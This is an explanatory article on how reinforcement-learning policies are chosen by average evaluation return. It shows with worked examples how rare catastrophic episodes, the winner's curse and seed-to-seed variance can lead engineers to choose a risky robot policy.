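# Choosing reinforcement learning policies by average evaluation return, and the rare catastrophes it can miss

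## How a trained policy gets chosen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a game, or a simulated or real robot), receives a numerical reward after each action, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Training usually produces many versions of the agent, some better than others. A common way to choose one is to run each version a few times and keep the one with the highest average score.

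Choosing the policy with the highest average evaluation return is sensible if a bad run is only a little worse than a good one. It is less clearly sensible if an agent does well almost every time but does something disastrous once in a hundred or a thousand runs.

### From one training run to a thousand candidates

Suppose an engineer trains a four-legged robot, in simulation, to carry parcels across a warehouse. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns the robot's observations into probabilities for its next action. With a shelf one metre ahead, a policy might assign probability 0.9 to turning left and 0.1 to stopping. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position until the robot delivers the parcel, fails, or reaches a limit of, say, 1,000 steps.

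The return is the total reward from one episode. A robot that earns 1 point, then 1 point, then 10 points for the delivery has a return of 12. Many researchers discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor just below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the same episode has a return of 1 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 10.

Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the quality of a policy by its expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes it could produce, each weighted by its probability. If a policy has a return of 100 on 99% of crossings and −900 on the 1% when the robot walks off the loading dock, its expected return is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−900) = 90. Engineers can calculate the expected return only for very small problems with known dynamics, so they otherwise estimate it by averaging the returns from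 test episodes. This average is called the mean evaluation return. If the engineer runs five test crossings and all go well, it is 100.

The engineer will also have more than one policy to test. Training involves randomness, which is fixed by a number called the seed, so identical code produces different policies with seed 1 and seed 2. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) attributes these differences to the neural network's random starting weights and the stream of experience each agent meets. Policies also vary with the hyperparameters, the settings the engineer fixes before the run, such as a learning rate of 0.0003 or 0.001. And because performance can fall as well as rise during training, the engineer saves copies of the policy along the way, called checkpoints. Five seeds, two learning rates and a checkpoint every 10,000 steps of a million-step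 run produce 5 × 2 × 100 = 1,000 policies, called the candidate pool. Testing each policy for five episodes takes 5,000 episodes in total, but the engineer sees only five episodes of any one policy.

### Three rules in common software

Few engineers write the selection step themselves. They call a library, and Echevarrieta and colleagues observed that people often take whatever policy the library returns without asking how the code selected it. They read through several libraries and found three selection rules. Two of the three depend on the sample mean,

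$$\tilde f(\pi; D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\tau \in D} r(\tau),$$

where π is the policy, D is a set of episodes, |D| is how many there are, and r(τ) is the return of episode τ. The rules differ in which episodes go into D, or in whether there is a D at all.

The simplest rule is to return the last policy without testing it. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used open-source library, does this by default because its designers wanted training to be able to continue from the current state. The rule works well only if training ended near its best point.

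Sample Factory and RL Games return the policy with the highest mean return over recent training episodes. This requires no extra episodes. But the policy changes while these episodes are collected, so the mean combines results from several policies. Training also adds randomness to the agent's actions to make it explore, which is normally left out during testing. The same episodes are also used both to update the policy and to evaluate it.

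The remaining rule uses separate validation episodes. The code interrupts training at intervals, runs the current policy in a test copy of the environment, and saves it if its mean return is the best so far. Stable-Baselines3 offers this as an option, and its *Callbacks* documentation page gives the defaults as five test episodes after every 10,000 calls to the simulator. With eight simulators running in parallel, each call covers eight steps, so tests are 80,000 steps apart unless the user corrects for it. By default the library also draws new starting positions for every test, so two checkpoints may face starting positions of different difficulty. The code stores only the best policy so far and its mean, and does not retest that policy, so a score from five lucky episodes stands until a later checkpoint beats it.

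Validation came closest to the best policy of the run in the experiments of Echevarrieta and colleagues, where "best" meant highest expected return.

Selection methods vary more in published work. *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Tensor Networks* (2022), a physics application, stored a snapshot every 5,000 training steps, evaluated each over 10,000 steps and kept the one with the highest score. The paper says this ensures that the policy can only improve with more training. That is certain for the recorded score, but true of the policy itself only as far as the evaluation is accurate. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranked 30 seeds by reward in simulation and ran the median one on a real robot arm, which compares training methods more fairly than using each method's luckiest seed. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned rewards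 for robots, fixed the choice in advance and reports the policy from iteration 40 of each run, regardless of the evaluation results. None of these methods focuses on the worst episodes. The checkpointing in TD7, a 2023 training algorithm, does, because it compares policies by their minimum return over the test episodes. This is partly for speed, since a test can stop as soon as one episode falls below the current checkpoint's score.

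### How a catastrophe shows up in the return

The left tail of a policy's return distribution is its worst episodes. For the parcel robot, it is the one crossing in a hundred in which the robot falls off the loading dock. A standard measure of the tail is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst stated fraction of episodes, such as the worst 5%. In every 100 crossings, the worst five are one with a return of −900 and four with a return of 100, so the CVaR is (−900 + 400) / 5 = −100, compared with an expected return of 90.

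An average can mislead when outcomes are skewed, even if none is catastrophic. Patterson and colleagues used one algorithm to train many agents to drive a simulated car up a hill. The agents took about 425 steps on average to reach the goal, but the most likely result for any one agent was about 500, and some needed only 250.

This arithmetic assumes that the fall from the dock scores −900. Someone chose that number when writing the reward, and there are other ways to treat a disaster.

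When the designer does include a penalty, it can be large. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot-arm project, uses a reward that subtracts 100 whenever the robot enters an abnormal or unsafe state. The positive terms add up to at most 1.2 per step, so one such state cancels the reward from more than 80 perfect steps. A catastrophe of this kind will lower the mean a lot if it happens during a test.

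In other tasks, the only consequence of a failure is that the episode ends early. In several standard simulated walking tasks, for example, the robot earns reward for every step it stays up and moves forward, and the episode ends if it falls. A walker that earns 3 points a step for 1,000 steps has a return of 3,000, but if it falls at step 200, its return is 600. On a real machine the fall might break a leg, but a policy that falls like this once in every hundred episodes loses only 24 points of expected return, or 0.8%, about as much as it would lose by walking slightly slower.

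Ending an episode early can even raise the score. In *Implicit assumption that episodes only finish once max_ep_steps is reached*, a bug report on the code server of Hamburg University of Technology, a developer warned that keeping the model with the best mean reward can mean "selecting models that fail as quickly as possible". If the robot loses a point for every step until it succeeds, a policy that tips over irrecoverably at step 10, ending the episode, scores −10, while one that keeps going for 200 steps without success scores −200. The developer suggested ranking by success rate instead, but noted that this does not work for tasks where the agent is meant to succeed several times in one episode.

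Finally, the reward may not reflect the harm at all. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot navigates a cluttered floor. One task includes a vase, which represents a fragile object, and the robot can hit it without any penalty. A policy that breaks the vase will therefore score the same as an otherwise identical one that does not, however many episodes an engineer runs.

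### Why safe reinforcement learning keeps a second score

Safety Gym counts most of its hazards separately from the reward. Like other work in safe reinforcement learning, which studies agents under explicit limits, it uses a number called cost. The cost is 1 for every step in which the robot does something unsafe, so three steps inside a danger zone add 3 to the cost, regardless of the reward collected there. The designer then sets a safety budget, the maximum average cost per episode allowed for a policy. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for such methods, uses a budget of 25. In *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, the costs include collisions, breaking a speed limit and touching the ground with a forbidden limb, and users can adjust the budget.

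Subtracting a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward can still favour an unsafe policy. The announcement of OpenAI's *Safety Gym* benchmark (2019) uses the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If a careful car makes 10 trips a day at 10 points each, it earns 100. A reckless car that makes 20 trips and has one collision, with a fine of 50, earns 150, so an agent that maximises reward drives recklessly. Under a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

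Ray and colleagues make the more general objection that a designer cannot work out, before training, which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Experiments in *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of vision-based tasks, support this. The researchers multiplied the cost by factors from 0.1 to 2.0, subtracted it from the reward, and got widely different mixtures of reward and cost. A well-tuned penalty did very well on some tasks, but the method had no way to meet a cost budget set in advance.

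*ROSARL* (2023) argues against separating cost from reward. It agrees that badly sized penalties cause trouble, but concludes that designers should find a better reward instead of adding a second signal and a new training objective. It adds that constrained methods tolerate too many violations because the usual budgets are large. This is a strong objection where catastrophes are concerned, because the budget in Safety Gym applies to the average cost. A policy with no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth averages 20 and passes a budget of 25. Ray and colleagues mention constraining the CVaR of the cost instead, but their benchmark does not do this.

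Measuring cost separately from return can change which policy is chosen. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the cost budget below every agent that stays within it, whatever their returns. A high average return therefore cannot make up for a violation, as long as the measured cost reflects it.

### A bad estimate or the wrong quantity

In the parcel robot example, suppose the engineer has two policies. The fast one gets a return of 100 on 99% of crossings and falls off the dock on the other 1%. The slow one never falls and always gets a return of 85. If the engineer tests each policy on five crossings, the average returns will usually be 100 and 85, and the engineer will keep the fast policy.

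If the reward for a fall is −1,900, the fast policy's true expected return is 99 − 19 = 80, below the slow policy's 85. The engineer's criterion was reasonable but the estimate was bad, and enough extra test episodes would have reversed the choice. Such noise is common. When *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested the same robot-arm checkpoints twice, the two success counts differed by 2.0 out of 10 on average, roughly what chance alone would produce.

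If the reward scores a fall at −900, as before, the fast policy's expected return is 90, and a million test episodes would only confirm that this beats the slow policy's 85. If the engineer still does not want a robot that walks off the dock once in a hundred trips, the fault is in ranking by the average. Ranking by the CVaR of the worst 5% would pick the slow policy, 85 against −100. Another view, roughly the one taken in *ROSARL*, is that −900 was too mild and the designer should have set a harsher penalty. The two camps disagree about whether anyone can find the right number beforehand. If the reward ignores the fall entirely, no statistic of the return will help, including CVaR.

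When the policy with the highest average return turns out to be dangerous, the average may have been badly estimated. Even an exact average might have been the wrong quantity to rank by.

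## Why the highest observed average can belong to a dangerous policy

Suppose an engineer has to choose between two policies for the same task. The safe policy returns 100 in every episode. The risky policy returns 105 in nearly every episode, but with probability p = 0.005, or once in 200 episodes on average, it has a catastrophe and returns −5,000. Its expected return is

$$0.995 \times 105 + 0.005 \times (-5{,}000) \approx 79.5,$$

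about 20 points below the safe policy. Anyone who knew both numbers and cared only about expected return would choose the safe policy. The engineer doesn't know them, and has to go by the mean evaluation return from n test episodes of each policy.

### How often the risky policy wins

If the risky policy has no catastrophe during the test, its mean evaluation return is exactly 105, which is higher than the safe policy's. The probability of this over n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n, where p is the probability of a catastrophe in each episode. For p = 0.005, this is 97.5% with 5 test episodes (the default in Stable-Baselines3), 95% with 10, 61% with 100, and 0.7% with 1,000.

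In a test of any of these sizes, a single catastrophe brings the risky policy's average below the safe policy's. Each catastrophe lowers the mean by 5,105/n, so one catastrophe in 100 episodes brings it down to 54, and one in 1,000 brings it to 99.9, just below the safe policy's. The risky policy can have a catastrophe and still come out ahead only if the test runs for more than 1,021 episodes. In any shorter test, it wins if and only if it has no catastrophes, so the engineer chooses wrongly with probability (1 − p)^n.

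The usual error bars don't reveal the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't yet been observed. If every observed return is 105, the sample standard deviation is zero and the confidence interval is 105 ± 0, whether there were five episodes or 500. The true standard deviation of a single episode's return is about 360, entirely because of the possible catastrophe. A real policy's good episodes would vary somewhat, which would widen the interval, but only enough to reflect that ordinary variation. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed returns, doesn't help either, because there is no −5,000 among them.

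Episodes without a catastrophe do put a limit on the likely failure rate. A policy with p = 0.03 would get through 100 episodes without a catastrophe only about 5% of the time, so after 100 such episodes the engineer can be fairly confident that p is below 3%. After n such episodes, the limit is roughly 3/n. A limit of 3% is much too loose to be useful here, since a policy with the same two returns and p = 0.03 would have an expected return of −48. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) state in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that confidence that the failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. Even that many may not be enough. For the risky policy 1/p is 200 episodes, and a test of that length still has a 37% chance of finding no catastrophe. Failures can also be much rarer than in this example, as the same researchers measured a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

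### What a larger pool does

Suppose the engineer has five risky policies with these same odds, alongside the safe one. A clean record for any of the five is enough to beat the safe policy, and the probability that at least one of m risky policies has a clean record is

$$1 - \bigl(1 - (1-p)^n\bigr)^m.$$

With five policies and 100 test episodes each, this is 99%, compared with 61% for one.

| Test episodes per policy | 1 risky candidate | 5 risky candidates | 50 risky candidates |
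|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 61% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 8% | 35% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 3% | 28% |

Adding safe policies to the pool doesn't change these figures. If 95 candidates always return 100 and the other five are risky, the engineer who tests each for 100 episodes and keeps the one with the highest mean still picks a risky policy 99% of the time.

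Longer tests can compensate. To keep the chance of a wrong choice below 5%, the engineer needs about 600 episodes per policy with one risky candidate, 915 with five, and 1,840 with 50. The last figure is higher partly because, past 1,021 episodes, a risky policy can have one catastrophe and still have the highest average. The number of episodes per policy grows far more slowly than the number of risky candidates, but every policy needs that many, so the 50 risky candidates alone take about 92,000 episodes.

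This can happen even when the candidates are identical. Five copies of the same checkpoint, each tested on freshly drawn episodes, would have the same 99% chance of producing at least one clean record, because the tests are independent. If the engineer instead tests all five on the same 100 starting positions, and all five fail from exactly the same rare position, they pass or fail together and the chance falls back to 61%. For neighbouring checkpoints from one training run, tested on a fixed set of starts, the chance is probably somewhere in between.

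Adding candidates also makes it more likely that the pool contains a better policy. Whether this benefit outweighs the extra chances for error depends on how large the errors are. In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) got different results on two simulated tasks. They trained 45 policies on each task, scored them in a learned simulator (a neural network that predicts how the environment will respond), and kept the policy with the highest predicted return. On a walking task, increasing the pool from 8 policies to 32 widened the gap between the chosen policy's true return and the best true return in the pool from 0.047 to 0.083 on a normalised scale. On a running task, the gap shrank from 0.0011 to 0.0001. The simulator had ranked the running policies almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.96, against 0.80 for walking), which left little error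 for a larger pool to pick up. The study is small, with only two tasks and overlapping pools, and its errors come from an inaccurate simulator, not from rare catastrophes. It therefore supports the mechanism but gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in cases like the parcel robot.

### The winner's curse

None of this is specific to reinforcement learning. *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms* (Jensen and Cohen, 2000) uses the name "multiple comparison procedure" for any process that scores several items and keeps the one with the highest score. It traces three faults of machine learning programs to such procedures, including overfitting, in which a program fits chance patterns in its data. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in decision analysis, where consultants estimate the value of each option and recommend the highest.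 "Winner's curse" is an older name for a closely related effect.

The claim is that the score of the winner is too high on average, even if every score in the pool is unbiased. The proof is short. Write μ for a candidate's true value and V for its estimated value. Let w be the candidate with the highest estimate and b the one that is truly best. Then

$$V_w - \mu_w \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b,$$

because V_w is at least V_b (w has the highest estimate) and μ_w is at most μ_b (b is truly best). If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero over many repetitions, so the left-hand side, the amount by which the winner disappoints, averages zero or more.

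The risky policy's mean evaluation return is an unbiased estimate of its true expected return, 79.5. Across all possible 100-episode tests, the estimate is 105 in 61% of them, 54 in 30%, and below 3 in the rest. But the engineer picks the risky policy only when its estimate is 105. When the choice is between one safe and one risky policy, the selected policy's estimate is too high by 15.5 points on average. With five risky candidates, it is too high by 25.3.

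How fast the curse grows with the number of candidates depends on the errors. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for the simplest case, in which all the candidates are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve. On average, the winner's score is too high by 0.56 standard deviations with two candidates, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. The increase slows because each new candidate is less likely to beat all the earlier ones. The curse is weaker when the errors are positively correlated, for the same reason that shared starting positions helped above.

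For catastrophes, it matters most which candidates this bias favors. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) applied Jensen and Cohen's argument to choosing among agents trained from different seeds. They point out that if some agents' scores vary more from game to game than others', keeping the highest score will often select the most variable agent over the one with the highest expected score. The bias gets worse with more agents and with fewer or shorter test episodes. It is worst when selecting on the single best score, but they argue that it also affects selecting on the mean, since a mean over a few episodes is noisy. In the example, the safe policy's observed average always equals its expected return, so only the risky policy can benefit from luck.

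High variance alone doesn't fully explain the example, though. Suppose a third policy returns 95 in most episodes and 5,200 with probability 0.005. Its expected return is about 120, the best of the three, and its variance is as large as the risky policy's. In 95% of 10-episode tests, it averages 95 and loses the comparison. An engineer running short tests will usually overrate a policy whose rare outcomes are disasters and underrate one whose rare outcomes are windfalls. Symmetric noise would make a policy look better than it is in about half of tests. The risky policy looks better than it is in 95% of them, because most tests slightly overestimate its return and the few others greatly underestimate it.

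### Testing the winner again

The standard remedy is to rerun the winning policy on new episodes and rely on the new score. Clary and colleagues recommend this, along with cross-validation and a Bonferroni adjustment, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons increases.

A fresh test removes the bias. The luck that led the engineer to choose the policy has no influence on new episodes, so the new mean is again an unbiased estimate of the policy's true average return, 79.5. But this only means that the estimates would average 79.5 over many engineers' tests. Any one engineer who runs 100 new episodes has a 61% chance of again seeing no catastrophes and a mean of 105, and only a 39% chance of discovering the problem. Retesting is therefore more useful for correcting a score inflated by ordinary noise than one inflated by the absence of a rare event.

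If a policy fails the retest, the engineer may naturally take the next policy with a clean record and retest that one. This turns the retest into another round of selection. With five risky candidates, the chance that at least one gets through both rounds of 100 episodes is 90%. The retest is a clean check only if the engineer responds to a failure by returning to the safe policy or by running more test episodes for every candidate.

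New episodes also carry over any flaws in the test itself. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines decisions evaluated with a predictive model and separates two sources of error, random noise and model bias. Holding out fresh data deals with the noise but doesn't remove the bias. If a simulator left out the edge of the loading dock, every retest would return 105, however many episodes the engineer ran.

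Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a judgement made before the test about which values are plausible. They show that choosing by the combined estimate avoids the curse. Suppose the engineer believes, before testing, that a policy scoring 105 has a 50% chance of being the risky kind and a 50% chance of being harmless. After 100 clean episodes, the chance that it is risky falls to 38%, and the combined estimate is 105 − 0.38 × 25.5, or about 95, so the engineer should keep the safe policy. If the prior chance is 20%, the estimate is about 102 and the engineer should switch. The dividing line is a prior of about 29%. Ben-Haim objects by asking where these probabilities come from, and I think this is the method's weak point, because after 100 clean episodes the choice still depends mostly on the prior.

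### The break-even failure rate

So far the risky policy has been a mistake because its expected return is lower. With a smaller p it would not be. The risky policy has the higher expected return whenever

$$105(1-p) - 5{,}000p > 100 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{5}{5{,}105} \approx 0.00098,$$

or fewer than one catastrophe in 1,021 episodes. The numerator is what the policy gains in a normal episode, and the denominator is the distance between a normal episode and a catastrophe. If p is 0.0005, the expected return is 102.4, and an engineer who ranks by expected return will choose the risky policy even with a perfect estimate.

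Uesato and colleagues do the same calculation for a self-driving car. If one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles, the break-even rate is one accident per 100 million miles. A company whose car has accidents more often than that is better off not deploying it, and would have to drive at least 100 million miles to find out.

There is a straightforward case for accepting the risk below break-even. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) presents the ordinary justification for maximising expected return, which is that if rewards measure how good the actions were, an agent should take the actions with the highest expected reward. Over many episodes, the average is also roughly what a company gets. With p = 0.0005, a company that runs 10,000 episodes should expect about five catastrophes and, after subtracting those losses, a total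 of about 1,024,500 points, compared with 1,000,000 from the safe policy. The company comes out behind only if there are ten or more catastrophes, which has a probability of about 3%. If −5,000 really covers all the harm from a catastrophe, refusing the risky policy means giving up 5 points an episode to avoid an expected loss of about 2.6.

This calculation assumes that another episode follows each catastrophe. If the first catastrophe ends the work permanently, the risky policy has a 0.7% chance of completing all 10,000 episodes. Its expected total is about 203,500, compared with 1,000,000 for the safe policy.

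Baumann and colleagues give the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that somebody destroys the robot. A detour takes 20 steps and is safe. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the detour 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually. They call these rewards non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many robots at one moment differs from a single robot's average over a long time.

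Someone who maximises expected return can reasonably reply that the engineer was right to use an average but ended the episode too early. If an episode is one trip, the return leaves out the deliveries that a destroyed robot never makes. If an episode is the robot's working life, those deliveries count, and the detour has the higher expected total for any working life of 23 trips or more.

Counting an agent's full life doesn't always correct a misleading average. Baumann and colleagues describe a game in which an agent starts with 100 points and stakes all of them on a coin toss every round, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The expected total grows by 5% a round and reaches about 13,150 after 100 rounds, but an agent that gets 50 heads and 50 tails has about half a point left. A few extremely lucky agents account for almost all of the average. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic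 reward increments* (2023) also uses the coin game and concludes that maximising expected value can produce policies whose long-term growth is negative.

Which side is right about a given robot depends mostly on whether anyone can pool the outcomes. A company with a thousand replaceable robots receives close to the average return, but a hospital with one robot doesn't, and a pedestrian whom the robot injures gets no share of the extra 24,500 points. For harms like that, the dispute goes back to whether −5,000 was the right penalty, and one response is to limit violations however high the return.

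Using a different statistic changes the break-even probability but doesn't eliminate it. Ranked by CVaR, the mean return over the worst 5% of episodes, the risky policy with p = 0.0005 scores 54 and loses. But it would win with any p below about one in 20,400, a threshold 20 times stricter than the one for the mean. The engineer still has to estimate CVaR from test episodes, and if no catastrophe occurs in those episodes, the estimate is 105, the same as the estimated mean.

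### When the argument fails

Catastrophes much more common than 1/n usually show up in a test of n episodes. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes has a 0.6% chance of showing no failures in 100 episodes, and the chance that at least one of five such policies shows none is only 3%. So bad estimates cause wrong choices mainly when the failure rate lies between the break-even rate and roughly 3/n. In the example, this range is 0.001 to 0.03 for tests of 100 episodes and 0.001 to 0.003 for tests of 1,000. It disappears after about 3,060 episodes without a failure, and an engineer who still prefers the risky policy is then probably right about its expected return. For the self-driving car, this happens at about 300 million miles.

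Bounded returns also limit the harm, at least as the return measures it. Suppose a catastrophe scores 0 instead of −5,000. The risky policy's expected return is then 104.5, and the engineer who picks it after a clean test has made no error by that standard. Uesato and colleagues explain the difference with Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. If returns lie within a range of width a, the number of test episodes that guarantees an overestimate of no more than ε, with probability 1 − δ, is

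$$n \ge \frac{a^2 \log(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, a range of 105 requires about 660 episodes, and a range of 5,105 requires about 1.56 million. The inequality covers the worst case, so these counts are far higher than this example needs, but they show why an evaluation routine that works well on ordinary benchmarks can fail when someone adds a large penalty. Bounding the return does not prevent physical damage, such as a robot breaking its leg in an episode that scores 0.

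The risky policy wins by only 5 points, and real candidates often differ by more. A safe policy that returned 110 would beat it in a test of any length, since a clean record can't score more than 105. Larger gaps also reduce the problem when errors follow a bell curve. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the original paper gives figures for three candidates whose true values are evenly spaced. When the spacing is zero, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard deviations. At a spacing of one standard deviation, the excess is 0.54 (corrected from 0.22 in the original paper), and the best candidate wins 73% of the time. At a spacing of three, the excess is 0.07 and the best candidate wins 98% of the time.

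The risky policy can also have the higher expected return if it does much better in normal episodes. If it returned 130 in a normal episode, its expected return at p = 0.005 would be 104.4. The engineer who kept it after a test with no catastrophes would then have chosen the policy with the higher expected return, but it would still cause a catastrophe every 200 episodes on average.

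## How much results vary between seeds, and how studies report them

In the example of the safe and risky policies, a normal episode always returned the same number, so only a catastrophe could change a policy's score. Real scores vary far more. If an engineer trains ten policies from ten seeds and tests each for a few episodes, the ten averages will usually differ for two reasons. The policies themselves can differ in quality, and each policy's return also varies from episode to episode. Choosing the policy with the highest average is useful only if the policies differ in quality. If all ten are equally good, chance alone determines which one scores highest.

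### Separating policies from episodes

Let σ_b be the standard deviation of expected return across policies trained from different seeds, and σ_w the standard deviation of one policy's return across episodes. If the engineer tests every policy for n episodes, the variance of the resulting scores is

$$\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n}.$$

If σ_b is 10 points and σ_w is 50, the variance with five test episodes is 100 + 500, and five-sixths of it comes from the test episodes rather than from real differences between policies. With 100 episodes it is 100 + 25, and four-fifths of it reflects real differences. Training more seeds doesn't reduce either term, but it gives a more precise estimate of the algorithm's average performance and gives the engineer more policies to choose from.

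*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) defines separate measures for the spread across training runs and the spread across rollouts (test runs, such as episodes) of a fixed policy. It also includes measures of spread across time within a single training run, because performance can fluctuate.

Clary and colleagues measured how much the scores of trained policies vary from episode to episode. They trained three standard algorithms on five Atari games, with ten seeds for each combination, and had each of the 150 policies play 100 episodes. For some combinations, the ten policies had very similar score distributions. A researcher who sampled only a few episodes from each would have seen ten different averages and could easily have attributed the differences to the seeds.

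The mean often described these policies poorly. On Breakout, the scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level, and the paper gives their mean as 209.3 with a standard error of 3.2. The standard error is small because there were so many games. If it covers all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of a single score is about 100, and the average of a five-game test typically differs from the policy's true mean by about 45 points.

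On Q\*bert, the scores of each policy trained with an algorithm called A2C had two peaks, and the mean of 2,425 lay between them, among the least common scores. On Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only when the researchers pooled the scores from all ten seeds, which suggests that training had produced two groups of policies. Choosing a better seed would help on Space Invaders but not on Q\*bert, where every policy sometimes did well and sometimes badly. None of these games has an outcome comparable to a robot falling off a loading dock, so the experiment is evidence that means can mislead, but not of how often they hide a disaster.

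### What the seed alone can change

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained an algorithm called TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the ten runs at random into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were far apart, and a t-test on them gave a p-value of 0.0016. Anyone who saw the curves labelled as two different algorithms would have concluded that one was better.

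Both groups came from the same algorithm, so a valid test should produce a p-value that small in only about one in 600 random splits. Either this split was very unusual or the p-value was too small, perhaps because the test compared whole learning curves, whose neighbouring points are closely related. The experiment shows that averages of five seeds can differ a lot, but a single split can't show how often they do.

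The same paper's other results are better evidence of how large the problem is. With five seeds per algorithm, the 95% interval for the mean return of PPO, another standard algorithm, ran from 1,920 to 4,165 on HalfCheetah. On a walking task, one algorithm beat another by 44%, but the interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%. The spread also depends on the task. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, TRPO's interval was only 2,854 to 3,076. Results also differed between implementations. Three published implementations of TRPO with the same network size averaged about 1,940, 830 and 210 on HalfCheetah, although the researchers did not use the same batch size for all three.

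Five seeds are too few to estimate how often training goes wrong. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, could run 100 seeds on each of six simulated locomotion tasks because their method needs little compute. It perturbs the weights of a linear policy in random directions and moves them towards the directions that earned more reward. It succeeded on about 70% of seeds for five of the tasks, but on only 20% for the walking robot Walker2d. At those rates, a researcher who ran three seeds would see all three fail about half the time on Walker2d, and all three succeed only about a third of the time on each of the other five tasks.

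Some of the failed seeds would have succeeded with more training. Others settled on behaviour that earned some reward but was hard to improve. Seeds that trained slowly on the humanoid robot produced strange gaits, including hopping on one leg, walking backwards and moving in a swirl. A score can hide such differences between policies. The humanoid earns 5 points for every step it stays upright, so one that stands still for 1,000 steps scores nearly 5,000. Some earlier papers had treated a score of 2,500 as success.

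### Whether newer algorithms are steadier

These experiments used algorithms from 2015 to 2018, so they can't establish how much current methods vary. Recent work suggests that the variation depends on the method. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained each of its methods with 50 seeds and recorded 501 checkpoints per run. Over the last 20 checkpoints, the return of a typical run of DQN, a long-established neural-network method, had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points, depending on the version and the task. For the paper's own method, which doesn't use a neural network, the standard deviation was at most 0.6. Some of DQN's fluctuation may come from noise in the tests rather than changes in the policy. Either way, if an engineer keeps the checkpoint with the highest score, luck can raise that score much more with DQN than with the paper's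 method.

The paper also illustrates how little even 50 seeds can establish about rare training failures. When all 50 runs of a method learned to complete a certain phase of the task, the 95% interval for the chance that a new run would do so was 92.9% to 100%. A method that fails on one seed in 20 would have about an 8% chance of succeeding on all 50.

Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning have similar trouble. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the number of seeds that a team needs to establish that one training configuration beats another. With the usual settings (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the standard formula is

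$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds per configuration, where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference. The team measured σ at about 5 percentage points. A 5-point gain therefore takes 16 seeds, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. The paper adds that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds, and that most of the team's own 2-point gains were not defensible either.

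Results vary similarly in robot simulation, where the intervals in *CRAX* averaged about 40% of the mean score with three seeds and 22% with five. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". The causes of variation it lists include the random starting weights, the order in which the algorithm replays past experience, differences between evaluation scenarios, and graphics processors that don't always carry out calculations in the same order.

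Because of the processors, training with the same seed does not reliably produce the same policy. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained one algorithm twice with the same list of 100 seeds and found only a small correlation between the two sets of scores. An engineer who likes the policy from seed 7 has to save its weights, because training again with seed 7 may well produce a different policy, which would need its own tests.

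### How the reported number gets chosen

Counts of how many runs studies use come mostly from critics and are several years old. Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs in seven well-known papers from 2015 to 2017. Most used three to five, and one used up to nine. Two averaged only their best runs, the top five in one paper and the top two or three in the other. Agarwal and colleagues cite 18 earlier papers on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an algorithm only two to three hours of play on each of 26 games. Of these, 15 used three or five runs, two used ten and one used 20. They attribute the small numbers to the computation required, since five runs on each of the 50 or so games in the full Atari benchmark take more than 1,000 days of processor time.

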